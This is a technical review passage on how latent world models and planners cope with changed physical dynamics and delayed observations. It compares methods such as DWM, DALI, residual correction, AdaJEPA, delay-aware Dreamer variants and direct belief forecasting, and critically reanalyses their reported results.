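A change in dynamics can make a planner fail. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm with its gripper closed pushed a box to a target, succeeding in 26 of 30 runs under ordinary conditions. A weight hidden in the right side of the box changed how it responded to pushes, and the arm then failed in all 30 runs. With a cloth under half of the track to make the friction uneven, the arm succeeded in only one of 30 runs, although the cloth also changed how the scene looked. Replanning at every step did not prevent these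 failures.

Changed dynamics do less harm in some other tasks. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) cut the moving mass in a point-maze task to a fifth of normal. Success with the cross-entropy method fell only from 84 to 82 percent, and damping 20 times stronger lowered it to 76 percent. They suggest that the model may infer the new dynamics from its last three frames. The task probably helps too, because an agent that drifts off course in a maze can steer back, while a box that has turned is hard to straighten with a closed gripper.

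### Separating the effects of actions from those of the world

On a tilted table, the block slides downhill whether or not the agent pushes it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, argue that ordinary training mixes this motion with the effects of actions, which makes the learned dynamics harder to transfer. They define the world effect as the change in the latent state that would occur if the agent did nothing:

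$$\Delta z_t^{\text{world}} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\, a_t = 0\right] - z_t$$

The action effect is whatever remains of the actual change. To teach a model to separate the two effects, DWM adds a second output, the world head, during training. The model receives the same history with two different actions, and one loss term pushes the world head towards the same output for both while keeping its outputs for different histories apart. Subtracting the world head's output from the full prediction leaves the action part, and another loss term discourages the two parts from pointing in the same direction in the latent space. The planner never uses the world head, so it adds no planning time.

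Zhang and colleagues tested DWM on PushT-W, a version of Push-T with a constant pull on the block. They trained on a pull of (45, 25), the horizontal and vertical components in the simulator's units, and held out two others. One, (90, 0), is 75 percent stronger than the training pull and points 29 degrees away from it. The other, (0, 45), is 13 percent weaker and points 61 degrees away.

| Measure | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel with DWM |
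|---|---|---|
| Planning success, training gravity | 32% | 44% |
| Planning success, held-out gravities combined | 30% | 44% |
| Error after one step, training gravity | 0.372 | 0.038 |
| Error after 20 steps, training gravity | 1.034 | 0.344 |

DWM keeps its advantage under new gravity, but LeWorldModel's score barely drops either. LeWorldModel already did badly at the gravity it was trained on, so its low score comes from the tilted task itself. It succeeds in 94 percent of episodes on ordinary Push-T, though the tilt may not account for the whole difference, because the PushT-W recordings come from random actions. The evidence that DWM protects against a change of tilt is therefore weaker than the evidence that it models a tilted table better. With 150 attempts per model, DWM's 12-point gain at the training gravity has a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 23 points, or wider if the attempts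 reused the same starts and goals.

Zhang and colleagues measured prediction error only at the training gravity, so its size under new gravities is unknown. They found that the action part of the prediction hardly changed direction under the held-out gravities. A clean separation would produce this result, but the rest of the prediction may not have followed the new gravity. Measuring the 20-step error at (90, 0) would show whether it did.

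Training LeWorldModel on more recordings of the block sliding on its own did not help. When Zhang and colleagues had the agent do nothing in 30 percent of the training frames, the model's success rate was 30 percent, about the same as before. With DWM, planning improved less than prediction. On Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, DWM cut the rollout error from 0.671 to 0.089 but raised success only from 36.8 to 42.8 percent.

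### Training on varied dynamics

DWM was trained on one value of gravity. The older remedy, domain randomization of the dynamics, trains the model on many values of friction, mass or gravity. Its benefit depends on whether the new value lies inside the training range, so that the model has to interpolate, or outside it, so that it has to extrapolate.

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), Prasanna, Farid and colleagues measured interpolation and extrapolation for DreamerV3. In CartPole they varied the length of the pole, training on 0.35 to 0.75 and testing on 0.1 to 1.0. In Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, they varied the strength of the motors, training on 0.5 to 1.5 and testing on 0.1 to 2.0. They also trained separate expert agents at selected values. In the table, a score of 1 matches the expert trained at the nearest value and 0 matches random actions, so the scores account for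 some values being harder than others. The first score in each pair is for interpolation and the second is for extrapolation.

| Training | CartPole, measurements | CartPole, images | Walker, measurements | Walker, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard value | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.06 | 0.89 / 0.48 | 0.96 / 0.46 |
| Varied values | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.57 |
| Varied, value added to the observation | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.64 |
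| Varied, value built into the world model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.62 |

Inside the training range, every agent trained on varied values performs close to the expert. Outside it, training on varied values helps, but most of the performance loss remains. In Walker with images, it raises the score from 0.46 to 0.57, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the expert.

The most dramatic apparent failure of extrapolation, the collapse in CartPole with images, is probably a failure of vision. Agents that receive measurements such as position and speed instead of images handle the same poles almost perfectly, even after training on a single length. Agents can therefore handle the physics of a long pole, and the trouble must lie mostly in recognizing one. Motor strength is a cleaner test because it is invisible in a still image, and agents tested on it score similarly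 with images and with measurements.

Some parameters also matter much less than others, so a wide test range does not guarantee a hard test. When Prasanna and colleagues varied gravity in CartPole from a tenth to twice its normal value, the agent trained only on normal gravity still scored 0.938 from image observations when gravity was outside the range.

### Telling the model about the dynamics

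The last two rows of the table add a second remedy. The agent receives the true value of the changed parameter, which researchers call the context $c$. The simpler method attaches it to each observation. During imagined rollouts there are no observations, so the latent state has to carry the value along. The contextual RSSM instead supplies it at every step:

$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c)$$

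The actor, the critic and the networks that predict images and rewards also receive the context. This works best in most tests, but not all. In Walker with measurements as input, when gravity and motor strength were both outside the training range, the contextual RSSM scored 0.677 and plain domain randomization scored 0.764. A network that never received a motor strength of 2.0 in training also has to extrapolate from that number.

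A robot also rarely has a sensor for friction. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, therefore infer the context from recent experience. Their method, DALI, adds a network $g$ that condenses the last $K$ steps into a short list of numbers, and trains it together with a small predictor $f$ to reduce the error in the next observation:

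$$\hat c_t = g(o_{t-K:t},\, a_{t-K:t-1}), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, \hat c_t) \rVert^2$$

This loss can fall when the numbers encode whatever the current observation leaves out, such as gravity. In Ball-in-Cup, Röder and colleagues changed one of these numbers while holding the rest of the model's input fixed. The ball in the imagined rollout then swung faster and on a shorter string, so this number had come to represent gravity and string length together.

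They trained on gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 and string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45, and tested down to 0.98 and 0.03 and up to 19.6 and 0.6. Inside the range, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95. The scores outside it were much lower:

| Ball-in-Cup, extrapolation | Measurements | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Varied dynamics only | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| True context, better of two versions | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Inferred context (DALI) | 0.37 | 0.27 |

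With images, DALI scores 96 percent higher than domain randomization, but the difference is only 0.13 on a scale where the same agent scores 0.94 inside the training range. DALI, which infers the context, also outscores the agents that received the true values here, perhaps because those agents overfitted to the training values. In Walker with images, however, an agent with the true context extrapolated best, scoring 0.777 against 0.758 for the better version of DALI.

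Inferring the new dynamics requires no retraining, but it takes time within the episode. Röder and colleagues estimate that a window of about 64 steps is enough in typical simulated control tasks, if the agent's behaviour is varied enough to expose the differences in dynamics. Until then, the agent has to act on a poor estimate. For example, it has no evidence about a block's friction until it touches the block.

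### Updating the model on new data

Extrapolation is hard because the model has no data from the new conditions, so the third remedy is to collect some. The three methods for doing this need very different amounts of resources. The table gives the success rates before and after.

| Method | What changed | New experience | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna loop, LeWorldModel | No change | 3,600 episodes | 92.7 → 95.0 |
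| Dyna loop, PLDM | No change | 7,200 episodes | 85.3 → 93.3 |
| Residual correction, real robot | Hidden weight | 3 episodes | 0 → 90 |
| Residual correction, real robot | Friction | 3 episodes | 3.3 → 100 |
| Residual correction, simulation | Centre of mass | 3 episodes | 0 → 56.7 |
| AdaJEPA, maze | One-fifth mass | The current episode | 82.0 → 86.7 |
| AdaJEPA, maze | 20 times the damping | The current episode | 76.0 → 78.7 |

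Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, alternates between acting in the real environment, improving the model and improving the behaviour. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, used it with a neural-network planner trained inside the world model. On the cube task, this planner had found a flaw in LeWorldModel, which predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper even when the grasp missed. They ran the planner in the environment, mixed the resulting episodes half and half with the original expert data, trained the world model further on the mixture and then retrained the planner.

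False grasps became much rarer, which shows that a model can learn from its planner's failures. The physics had not changed, so the result does not test adaptation to a new friction or mass. The method also requires many failures. If the planners failed as often while collecting data as they did in the tests, about 400 of LeWorldModel's 3,600 episodes were failures. These are easy to produce in a simulator, but a real robot would have to drop or miss the cube each time. A second round brought LeWorldModel no further gain in validation, but PLDM needed it.

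**Residual correction.** Suliga and colleagues leave the original weights unchanged and train small added networks to correct the model's predictions. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) had already used a learned correction of this kind to transfer a world model from simulation to reality. Suliga and colleagues place corrections inside the predictor and on its output. The corrections start at zero, so the model's predictions are unchanged at first. The added networks then learn from the difference between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the next real image. The method doesn't need rewards or a measurement of what has changed.

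The three episodes on the real robot contained only 24 frames, and at least the first episode was probably a failure because the uncorrected model was still controlling the robot. A control step took about 28 seconds, so collecting the frames took roughly 11 minutes if each frame corresponds to one step. Such a slow cycle suits a box that stays where the robot leaves it, but the sliding block would have stopped long before the second decision.

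Adapting all the predictor's parameters on the same data worked equally well for friction but reached only 20 percent with the hidden weight. In simulation, placing the corrections in two locations also did better, reaching 56.7 percent compared with 32.7 percent for the best method with a single location. The 56.7 percent is an average over three adaptation runs that varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points.

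To find out what the corrections had learned, Suliga and colleagues trained another set on three episodes with the ordinary box, then tested it on the box with the shifted centre of mass. This set removed nearly as much prediction error from the side camera's view as the set trained on the shifted box, and about 72 percent as much from the wrist camera's view. But it succeeded in only 6 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent for the set trained on the shifted box. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore had little to do with the new physics, and the plan's success depended on the small remainder.

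Adapting a model to new dynamics can also make it worse under the original ones. In simulation, success on the ordinary box fell from 85.3 percent to 54 percent when the corrections for the shifted box were left on. Corrections from simulation gave no successes on the real robot. An agent that meets both boxes would need a separate set of corrections for each, and a way to tell which set to use.

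AdaJEPA avoids this kind of forgetting by starting every episode from the original model. After each group of five actions, it compares the predicted latent state with the real one and takes a single training step on the last few transitions before replanning, usually changing only the final layers of the encoder and predictor. In Push-T, this added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of replanning on a powerful data-centre chip. AdaJEPA needs no practice episodes, but a mistake early in an episode may be impossible to undo.

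The gains under changed physics were only three to five points, which could be chance with 150 episodes per condition. The original model still solved most of the mazes, so there was also little room for improvement. The same method helped more in mazes with unfamiliar layouts, where success rose from 49.3 to 70.7 percent when it updated the first layer of the predictor instead of the last. It has not been tested on a change as destructive as the hidden weight.

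### Planning cautiously where models disagree

The fourth remedy leaves the model uncorrected and tries to avoid relying on it where it is likely to be wrong. The usual method trains several models on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the data are plentiful, the models tend to agree, and where they have to extrapolate, their predictions tend to spread out, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains. An algorithm called MOPO subtracts this disagreement $u$ from the predicted reward, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets the degree of caution:

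$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses such disagreement to restrain policies learned from recorded data for real robots. In experiments with a four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a larger $\lambda$, which means more caution, narrowed the gap between imagined and simulator rewards but also lowered the imagined reward.

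However, disagreement between models is a poor warning of changed physics. The block on the slippery table looks ordinary, and a push at 1 metre per second is an ordinary action. Every model trained at a friction of 0.5 will predict a slide of 0.10 m, so their predictions match and the penalty stays near zero. The error becomes detectable only when the block slides and produces a large surprise.

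Disagreement may identify the wrong danger even when the physics stays the same. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested disagreement with a simulated robot that used a laser scanner to measure distances and had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Each figure is the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Penalty in the planner's cost | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
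|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision risk, learned from past episodes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Short predicted time to a collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Small predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The rise from 26 to 34 percent could be chance, but penalizing disagreement clearly did not help, while the other three penalties did. Wang's explanation is that the models disagree where motion is hard to predict, while collisions happen close to obstacles, and the two had a correlation of only 0.11. A planner that avoids unpredictable places may choose a narrow gap whose outcome all the models predict confidently. The two most effective penalties still rely on predicted distances, so they could also fail if a robot brakes badly on a wet floor.

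Disagreement becomes more useful if the models represent different physics. Suppose one model learned at a friction of 0.5 and another at 0.25, and the planner minimizes the average of their squared distances from the target. This average penalizes disagreement because it equals the squared distance of the mean prediction from the target plus the variance between the models. For the target at 10 cm, the best push releases the block at about 0.77 metres per second, and the block stops at 6 cm on the rougher surface or 12 cm on the smoother one. The largest miss falls from 10 cm to 4 cm, but the agent now misses on the rougher surface, where the original plan was exact.

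## What happens when observations arrive late?

When an image arrives late, the plan starts from where the block used to be, so it can fail even if the model correctly predicts the effect of every push. Changed friction, by contrast, makes the predictions wrong even when the rollout starts from the block's true position.

An observation delay is fixed if every observation takes the same number of control steps, $d$, to reach the agent, as when image processing always takes a fifth of a second. It is random if that number varies, as it may on a congested wireless link. Under a random delay, the agent may receive two images at one step and none at the next, and an older image may arrive after a newer one.

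### The extended state

Suppose for now that each observation reveals the full state. Under a fixed delay, the agent's best information about the present is the last known state plus the actions it has taken since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, a_{t-d+1},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1})$$

In Push-T with a delay of three steps, the extended state $x_t$ consists of the block's position three steps ago and the three pushes since then. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that a delayed problem restated in terms of $x_t$ has the Markov property again, and that its best policy is also the best one for the original delayed problem. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore apply without modification.

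The drawback is its size. If an agent has four possible actions, a delay of 10 steps allows about a million action sequences after each known state. A policy that has to learn the right response to each sequence separately will learn very slowly. A world model can speed up learning by predicting the state each sequence leads to, since many sequences of pushes leave the block in much the same place.

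### A loss that no model can prevent

A perfect model cannot always make up for a delay. Karamzade and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper with an example containing two ordinary states and a trap. The right action is action 1 in state 1, where it earns one point, and action 2 in state 2, where it earns nothing. After a right action, the environment moves to state 1 with probability $1-\delta$ and to state 2 with probability $\delta$, where $\delta$ is at most one half. A wrong action leads to the trap, where the agent earns nothing from then on.

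Without a delay, the agent always knows which state it is in and never falls into the trap. With a delay of one step, it knows the previous state but not the outcome of the latest random move. Its best policy is to take action 1 every time, which avoids the trap with probability $1-\delta$ at each step after the first. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Starting from state 1, the best achievable values without and with the delay are

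$$V^* = \frac{1-\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \tilde V^* = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, these come to:

| Randomness $\delta$ | Value without delay | Value with one step of delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90.1 | 9.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 2.0 | 4% |

In the first row, the delay does not reduce performance, because the last known state and action fully determine the present state. In the other rows, performance falls because of chance events since the last observation. The example is deliberately harsh, since most tasks do not have a trap one step away. If a push turns the T-shaped block a degree more than expected, for instance, the next push will usually still be reasonable. But the example does show that a fall in performance under delay is not in itself evidence of a bad world model.

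### Four versions of Dreamer for fixed delays

Karamzade and colleagues adapted DreamerV3 to fixed delays in four ways. A delay hardly complicates training the world model. By the time the agent learns from a recording, all of its images have arrived, so the training program can match each image with the step at which the camera took it. The delay complicates the actor's task more, because the actor has to choose actions while the latest $d$ images are still on their way. Here $m_t$ denotes the full latent state $(h_t, z_t)$. The four versions differ in what the actor receives and in whether it trained with the delay.

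| Version | Actor's input | Trained with the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Present latent state, predicted by a $d$-step rollout from $m_{t-d}$ | No |
| Latent | The same prediction | Yes |
| Memoryless | $m_{t-d}$ alone | Yes |
| Extended | $m_{t-d}$ and the $d$ actions since | Yes |

A memoryless actor does not receive the actions taken since its latest observation, but it chose those actions itself. Because no new observation has arrived since then, the network can in principle learn to account for them. This works only if the delay is constant or the actor also receives its length.

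The table gives average returns over five training runs. The first three tasks use images, and Swimmer uses measurements such as joint angles.

| Task and version | Delay 2 | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Walker** | | | | |
| Extended | 932 | 822 | 657 | 474 |
| Memoryless | 896 | 819 | 500 | 399 |
| Latent | 945 | 719 | 344 | 166 |
| Agnostic | 916 | 524 | 219 | 147 |
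| **Cheetah** | | | | |
| Extended | 872 | 816 | 640 | 493 |
| Memoryless | 840 | 812 | 611 | 396 |
| Latent | 873 | 784 | 542 | 273 |
| Agnostic | 799 | 533 | 251 | 119 |
| **Acrobot** | | | | |
| Extended | 301 | 301 | 279 | 139 |
| Memoryless | 355 | 285 | 191 | 108 |
| Latent | 375 | 336 | 328 | 213 |
| Agnostic | 396 | 383 | 326 | 230 |
| **Swimmer** | | | | |
| Extended | 229 | 236 | 213 | 285 |
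| Memoryless | 251 | 262 | 255 | 200 |
| Latent | 298 | 283 | 259 | 316 |
| Agnostic | 306 | 306 | 302 | 298 |

On Walker and Cheetah, two simulated running robots, the four versions perform fairly similarly at a delay of two steps but very differently at 20. Latent's performance drops steeply even though it trained with the delay. It has to make 20 predictions in a row before it can act, and their errors compound. Extended and Memoryless don't predict ahead like this when they act, and their performance drops the least.

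Karamzade and colleagues report that Extended outperforms Agnostic by an average of 250 percent on the six image tasks. That average depends heavily on how one weights the tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, Extended scores 103 at a delay of 20 and Agnostic scores 2.3, a ratio of about 45 even though both scores are low. At the same delay, Extended's returns on all six tasks add up to 2,310, about double Agnostic's total of 1,119.

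The ranking reverses on Acrobot. At a delay of 20, Agnostic scores 230 and Extended 139, a gap several times the standard errors of 17 and 8. On Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a fluid, Agnostic's score barely drops as the delay grows from 2 to 20. The rollout probably stays accurate enough there that learning the policy without a delay is an advantage. Extended's actor has to learn the combined effect of up to 20 recent actions with the same amount of training.

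Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, is a different kind of exception. DC-AC, a 2020 method that uses the extended state but no world model, scores −7.2 at a delay of 20, while the four Dreamer versions score between −23 and −26. DC-AC had twice as much experience, but ordinary Dreamer also does poorly on Reacher without any delay. Karamzade and colleagues suspect that Dreamer's 16-step imagined rollouts are poorly suited to Reacher's short episodes.

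**Critics with hindsight.** Besides its input, Extended has an advantage in its critic. The critic is needed only during training, when the late observations have already arrived, so it can judge each action from the state in which the agent actually took it. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (López and Cruz, November 2026) tested this idea separately, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a world model, on eight control tasks with fixed delays from 0 to 16 steps. The score is the average normalised return over that range of delays, where 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the best single episode of any method.

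On Pendulum, where the agent must swing a rod upright, giving the critics the true state raised the score from 0.18 to 0.63 without changing the actor's input. Giving the actor the extended state raised it to 0.81 with ordinary critics and 0.86 with hindsight critics. In four of the eight tasks, including Hopper and balancing an upright pole, no combination of algorithm, input and critic reached 0.3, even when a network predicted the current state for the actor.

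### Random delays and images out of order

Random delays, unlike fixed ones, can make observations arrive out of order. If every observation reveals the full state, the agent can ignore an observation that arrives after a newer one. But a late camera image can still be useful, because it may show a corner of a block that a robot arm covers in the newer image.

One way to handle out-of-order observations is to make the agent use them in order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) assumes that the agent uses a state only after it has received and used all the earlier ones. If one observation is late, the agent can't use any newer ones until it arrives.

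Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, instead use every image as soon as it arrives. Their agent, DA-Dreamer (for "delay-aware"), needs a timestamp on each image and an upper limit on the delay. At time $t$ it works through the recent steps $\tau$ in order and applies one of two rules to each:

$$m_\tau \sim \begin{cases} q(m_\tau \mid m_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1}, o_\tau) & \text{if } o_\tau \text{ has arrived by time } t \\ p(m_\tau \mid m_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1}) & \text{if it has not} \end{cases}$$

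The first rule is the posterior and the second is the prior, both of which DreamerV3 already has. Suppose it is step 14. The images up to step 10 have all arrived, and so has the image from step 12, but those from steps 11, 13 and 14 have not. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from a saved latent state for step 10, which no later arrival can change.
2. It predicts step 11 with the prior.
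3. It computes step 12 with the posterior, using the image.
4. It predicts steps 13 and 14 with the prior and chooses its action from the result.
5. At step 15 the image from step 11 arrives. The agent goes back to the saved state for step 10, computes steps 11 and 12 with the posterior, and predicts steps 13 to 15 with the prior.
6. It saves the new latent state for step 12, because step 13 is now the earliest one without an image.

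The agent has to go back because it cannot always add an old image to its current estimate. Suppose the task depends on whether a lamp has flashed an odd or an even number of times. If one image is missing, the agent's estimate is 50–50 from then on, whatever the later images show. When the missing image arrives, updating that estimate gives 50–50 again, but recomputing from before the gap gives the answer.

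The method approximates the belief state in two ways. It does not use the image from step 12 to revise its guess about step 11, although a full calculation would. In most experiments, it also follows a single sample of the latent state rather than a whole distribution. Following several samples usually helped a little. Karamzade and colleagues suggest that one sample is nearly enough because the deterministic part of the latent state preserves information over many steps.

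The actor trains on estimates computed in the same way, from recordings that include each observation's delay. However, this training takes place in imagination, so it covers only the case where no further image arrives.

#### Results on MuJoCo

The first tests used six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with measurements as input. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average return with delays drawn evenly from 0 to 10 steps, then from 0 to 20. DCAC is the method listed above as DC-AC, and Encoding is another method for handling delays without a world model. Stack-Dreamer gives Dreamer all the recent observations at once, with zeros in place of missing ones.

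| Task | DCAC | Encoding | Stack-Dreamer | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,841 / 2,145 | 4,189 / 4,243 | 1,960 / 1,045 | 4,985 / 2,959 |
| Hopper | 2,395 / 6 | 2,374 / 1,707 | 2,694 / 2,982 | 2,251 / 1,714 |
| Humanoid | 1,063 / 112 | 552 / 546 | 522 / 418 | 1,854 / 856 |
| HumanoidStandup (thousands) | 145 / 140 | 113 / 118 | 93 / 101 | 220 / 196 |
| Reacher | −6.4 / −6.6 | −6.8 / −7.2 | −6.8 / −6.7 | −6.4 / −7.1 |
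| Swimmer | 41 / 34 | 122 / 118 | 347 / 348 | 347 / 350 |

DA-Dreamer has the highest average in 7 of the 12 conditions, including two ties with Stack-Dreamer on Swimmer, so the paper's description of it as consistently better than the other methods is too strong. Its lead is clear on the two humanoid tasks, which have the most measurements, but Encoding is well ahead on HalfCheetah with the longer delays, and Stack-Dreamer is well ahead on Hopper. The tasks in this comparison also do not test DA-Dreamer's main strength, since every observation reveals the full state and the agent could safely discard the ones that arrive out of order.

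#### Results with images

Four Meta-World robot-arm tasks with image input are closer to the intended use. Each episode lasts only 50 steps, so an agent that reacts late may run out of time. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of DA-Dreamer and an agent that treats the newest available image as current.

| Task | Delay 0–5: newest image | Delay 0–5: DA-Dreamer | Delay about 20: newest image | Delay about 20: DA-Dreamer |
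|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button past a wall | 99 | 90 | 12 | 91 |
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slide a plate | 69 | 97 | 5 | 45 |
| Reach a point | 100 | 100 | 25 | 100 |

With short delays, the simple agent is good enough for three of the four tasks. With delays of about 20 steps, it fails most attempts on every task except closing the drawer, which barely requires sight. DA-Dreamer still succeeds almost every time on three tasks. On the fourth, the plate task, its success rate is 45 percent, plus or minus 33 points. The long delays are nearly constant, with a standard deviation of one step, so this comparison is mostly evidence about long delays and weaker evidence about images that arrive in the wrong order.

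A third agent did nothing until a new image arrived, a common precaution in robotics. Even with delays of 0 to 5 steps, it succeeded only at closing the drawer and, in 5 percent of attempts, at reaching a point.

#### Delays that differ from training

Robots often face delays that nobody measured in advance. Karamzade and colleagues trained each method on MuJoCo with delays from 0 to 20 steps, then tested it with delays from 0 to 10, from 10 to 20, and close to 10. A good method should improve when delays get shorter, because an agent could always hold back an observation that arrives early. DA-Dreamer did much better under shorter delays and lost little under longer ones. Stack-Dreamer gained little from shorter delays and did much worse under longer ones, probably because its encoder relied on the pattern of missing entries in training. No test delay exceeded the training maximum of 20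 steps, so the results do not show how DA-Dreamer performs beyond it.

They also trained an ordinary Dreamer without delay and added the filtering only at test time, much like the earlier Agnostic version. With delays from 0 to 10, HalfCheetah's return was 2,642, about half of what training with the delay achieved. Compared with training with the delay, Reacher and Swimmer did about as well, Humanoid was slightly lower, and HumanoidStandup was higher, at 268,000 against 220,000. Hopper's results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. Adding the filter after training is therefore a reasonable option for an agent that will meet several unknown delays, provided it is tested on the task in question.

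With the filter, an image that arrives 20 steps late forces the agent to recompute 20 latent states before it can act, so memory and computing time grow in proportion to the longest delay allowed. Where images are missing, the filter still has to predict each state from the previous prediction.

### Forecasting the present in one step

A network can avoid the chain of predictions by learning to predict the present state directly from the extended state. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays*, do this with a transformer, a network that can relate any part of its input to any other part. It takes the last known state and the $d$ actions since, and outputs all $d$ missing states at once. No predicted state is used as input for another, so an error in one does not carry over to the next. A policy trained with SAC then acts on the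 last predicted state as if there were no delay.

This removes the compounding, but it does not guarantee a smaller error. With the one-step error $e$ and the sensitivity $L$ from the earlier bound, direct forecasting has the better guarantee if its own worst error satisfies

$$e_{\text{direct}} \le e\,\frac{L^d - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $e = 0.01$, $L = 1.1$ and a delay of 20 steps, the right-hand side is 0.57. The error of a direct forecast has to stay below that, but a direct forecast is harder to learn because the network must capture the combined effect of 20 actions instead of the effect of one. Experiments have to show whether it succeeds. On recordings from three running and hopping tasks, the error of direct forecasts grew much more slowly with the delay than the errors of step-by-step methods. Both guarantees also include the same additional term for the loss that remains even with a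 perfect forecast, as in the trap example.

The next table gives returns at fixed delays of 8, 32 and 128 steps, normalised so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches SAC without a delay. BPQL is a 2023 method whose actor uses the extended state.

| Task | BPQL | Delayed Dreamer | Direct forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.41 |
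| Hopper | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.77 / 0.68 / 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 / 0.37 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.40 |

At a delay of 8 steps, BPQL is slightly better than direct forecasting on all three tasks. At 128 steps, BPQL loses nearly all of its score, while direct forecasting still scores about 0.4 on two tasks and 0.2 on Hopper. When delays are random, direct forecasting does better at much shorter delays. On Walker2d, BPQL's score falls from 1.07 with a fixed delay of 8 steps to 0.40 with delays drawn evenly from 1 to 8 steps, even though these are shorter on average. Direct forecasting scores 1.11 with the same random delays.

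Part of the advantage may come from the transformer also receiving the rewards for steps whose states have not arrived yet. In these tasks the reward depends mostly on forward speed, so it roughly indicates how fast the robot has just been moving. In the Dreamer experiments of 2024, the rewards were as late as the observations. An agent with late rewards might do considerably worse at 128 steps than these figures suggest.

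The comparison with Dreamer is also limited. The Dreamer baseline predicts the present through a rollout, as the Latent and Agnostic versions do, so its low scores are weak evidence about the Extended version, which held up best under long delays.

Direct forecasting depends on good recordings made without a delay. Wu and colleagues trained the transformer on an existing dataset that mixes random, mediocre and expert behaviour. When they instead trained it from scratch alongside the policy, at a delay of 32 steps, scores on all three tasks were about 0.1. Training the pretrained transformer further on the agent's own experience raised the score on Hopper from 0.68 to 0.84 and on Walker2d from 0.64 to 0.96, but did not help on HalfCheetah.

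Its forecasts take about 4 milliseconds whether the delay is 8 steps or 128, while the Dreamer baseline's rollout takes 1.9 milliseconds for 8 steps and 26.5 for 128. At short delays, the rollout is faster and its errors have fewer steps over which to compound.

### When only some of the sensors are late

A robot's joint readings are usually available almost immediately, while its camera images take time to process. *SwingRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a hoisting task. A robot arm has to lower a block hung from four cables so that the block's four sockets slide over four upright pins, while wind makes the block swing. The world model starts from the newest camera measurement and predicts forward using the commands the arm has carried out since then. It then replaces the predicted arm position with the current joint reading. Each new camera measurement restarts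 the prediction, so errors cannot build up for longer than the camera delay.

In simulation with strong gusts, Wang and colleagues compared this with a controller that keeps the last image received. They counted an attempt as successful only if the block did not touch a pin before insertion. Some frames never arrived, and the table gives success rates in percent for two levels of frame loss.

| Frames lost | Delay | Last image held | World model |
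|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 seconds | 44.9 | 69.1 |
| 30% | 0.2 seconds | 35.5 | 69.9 |
| 50% | 0.1 seconds | 10.9 | 69.9 |
| 50% | 0.2 seconds | 3.1 | 69.5 |

With one extra control step of delay, the simple controller loses 8 or 9 points and the world model loses nothing measurable. These conditions favor prediction because the model receives the cable length, block weight and wind as inputs and has to predict only a few steps at a time. On a real rig with a delay of about 0.1 seconds, the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with the world model and 16 of 20 without it. With additional frames removed, the results were 17 against 14 and 15 against 12. The world model did better in all three comparisons, but even the combined difference (50 successes against 42, in 60 attempts each) could be due to chance.

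Sensors that refresh at different rates cause a milder, more regular kind of delay. In *World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations*, Anand, Anand and Vishe (2026) asked what timing information a model should receive. They trained transformer world models on three simulated walking and running robots whose slowest sensors refreshed every 10 steps on average and kept their last reading between refreshes. Some models also received the age of each reading, and some received both the age and the time until the next reading.

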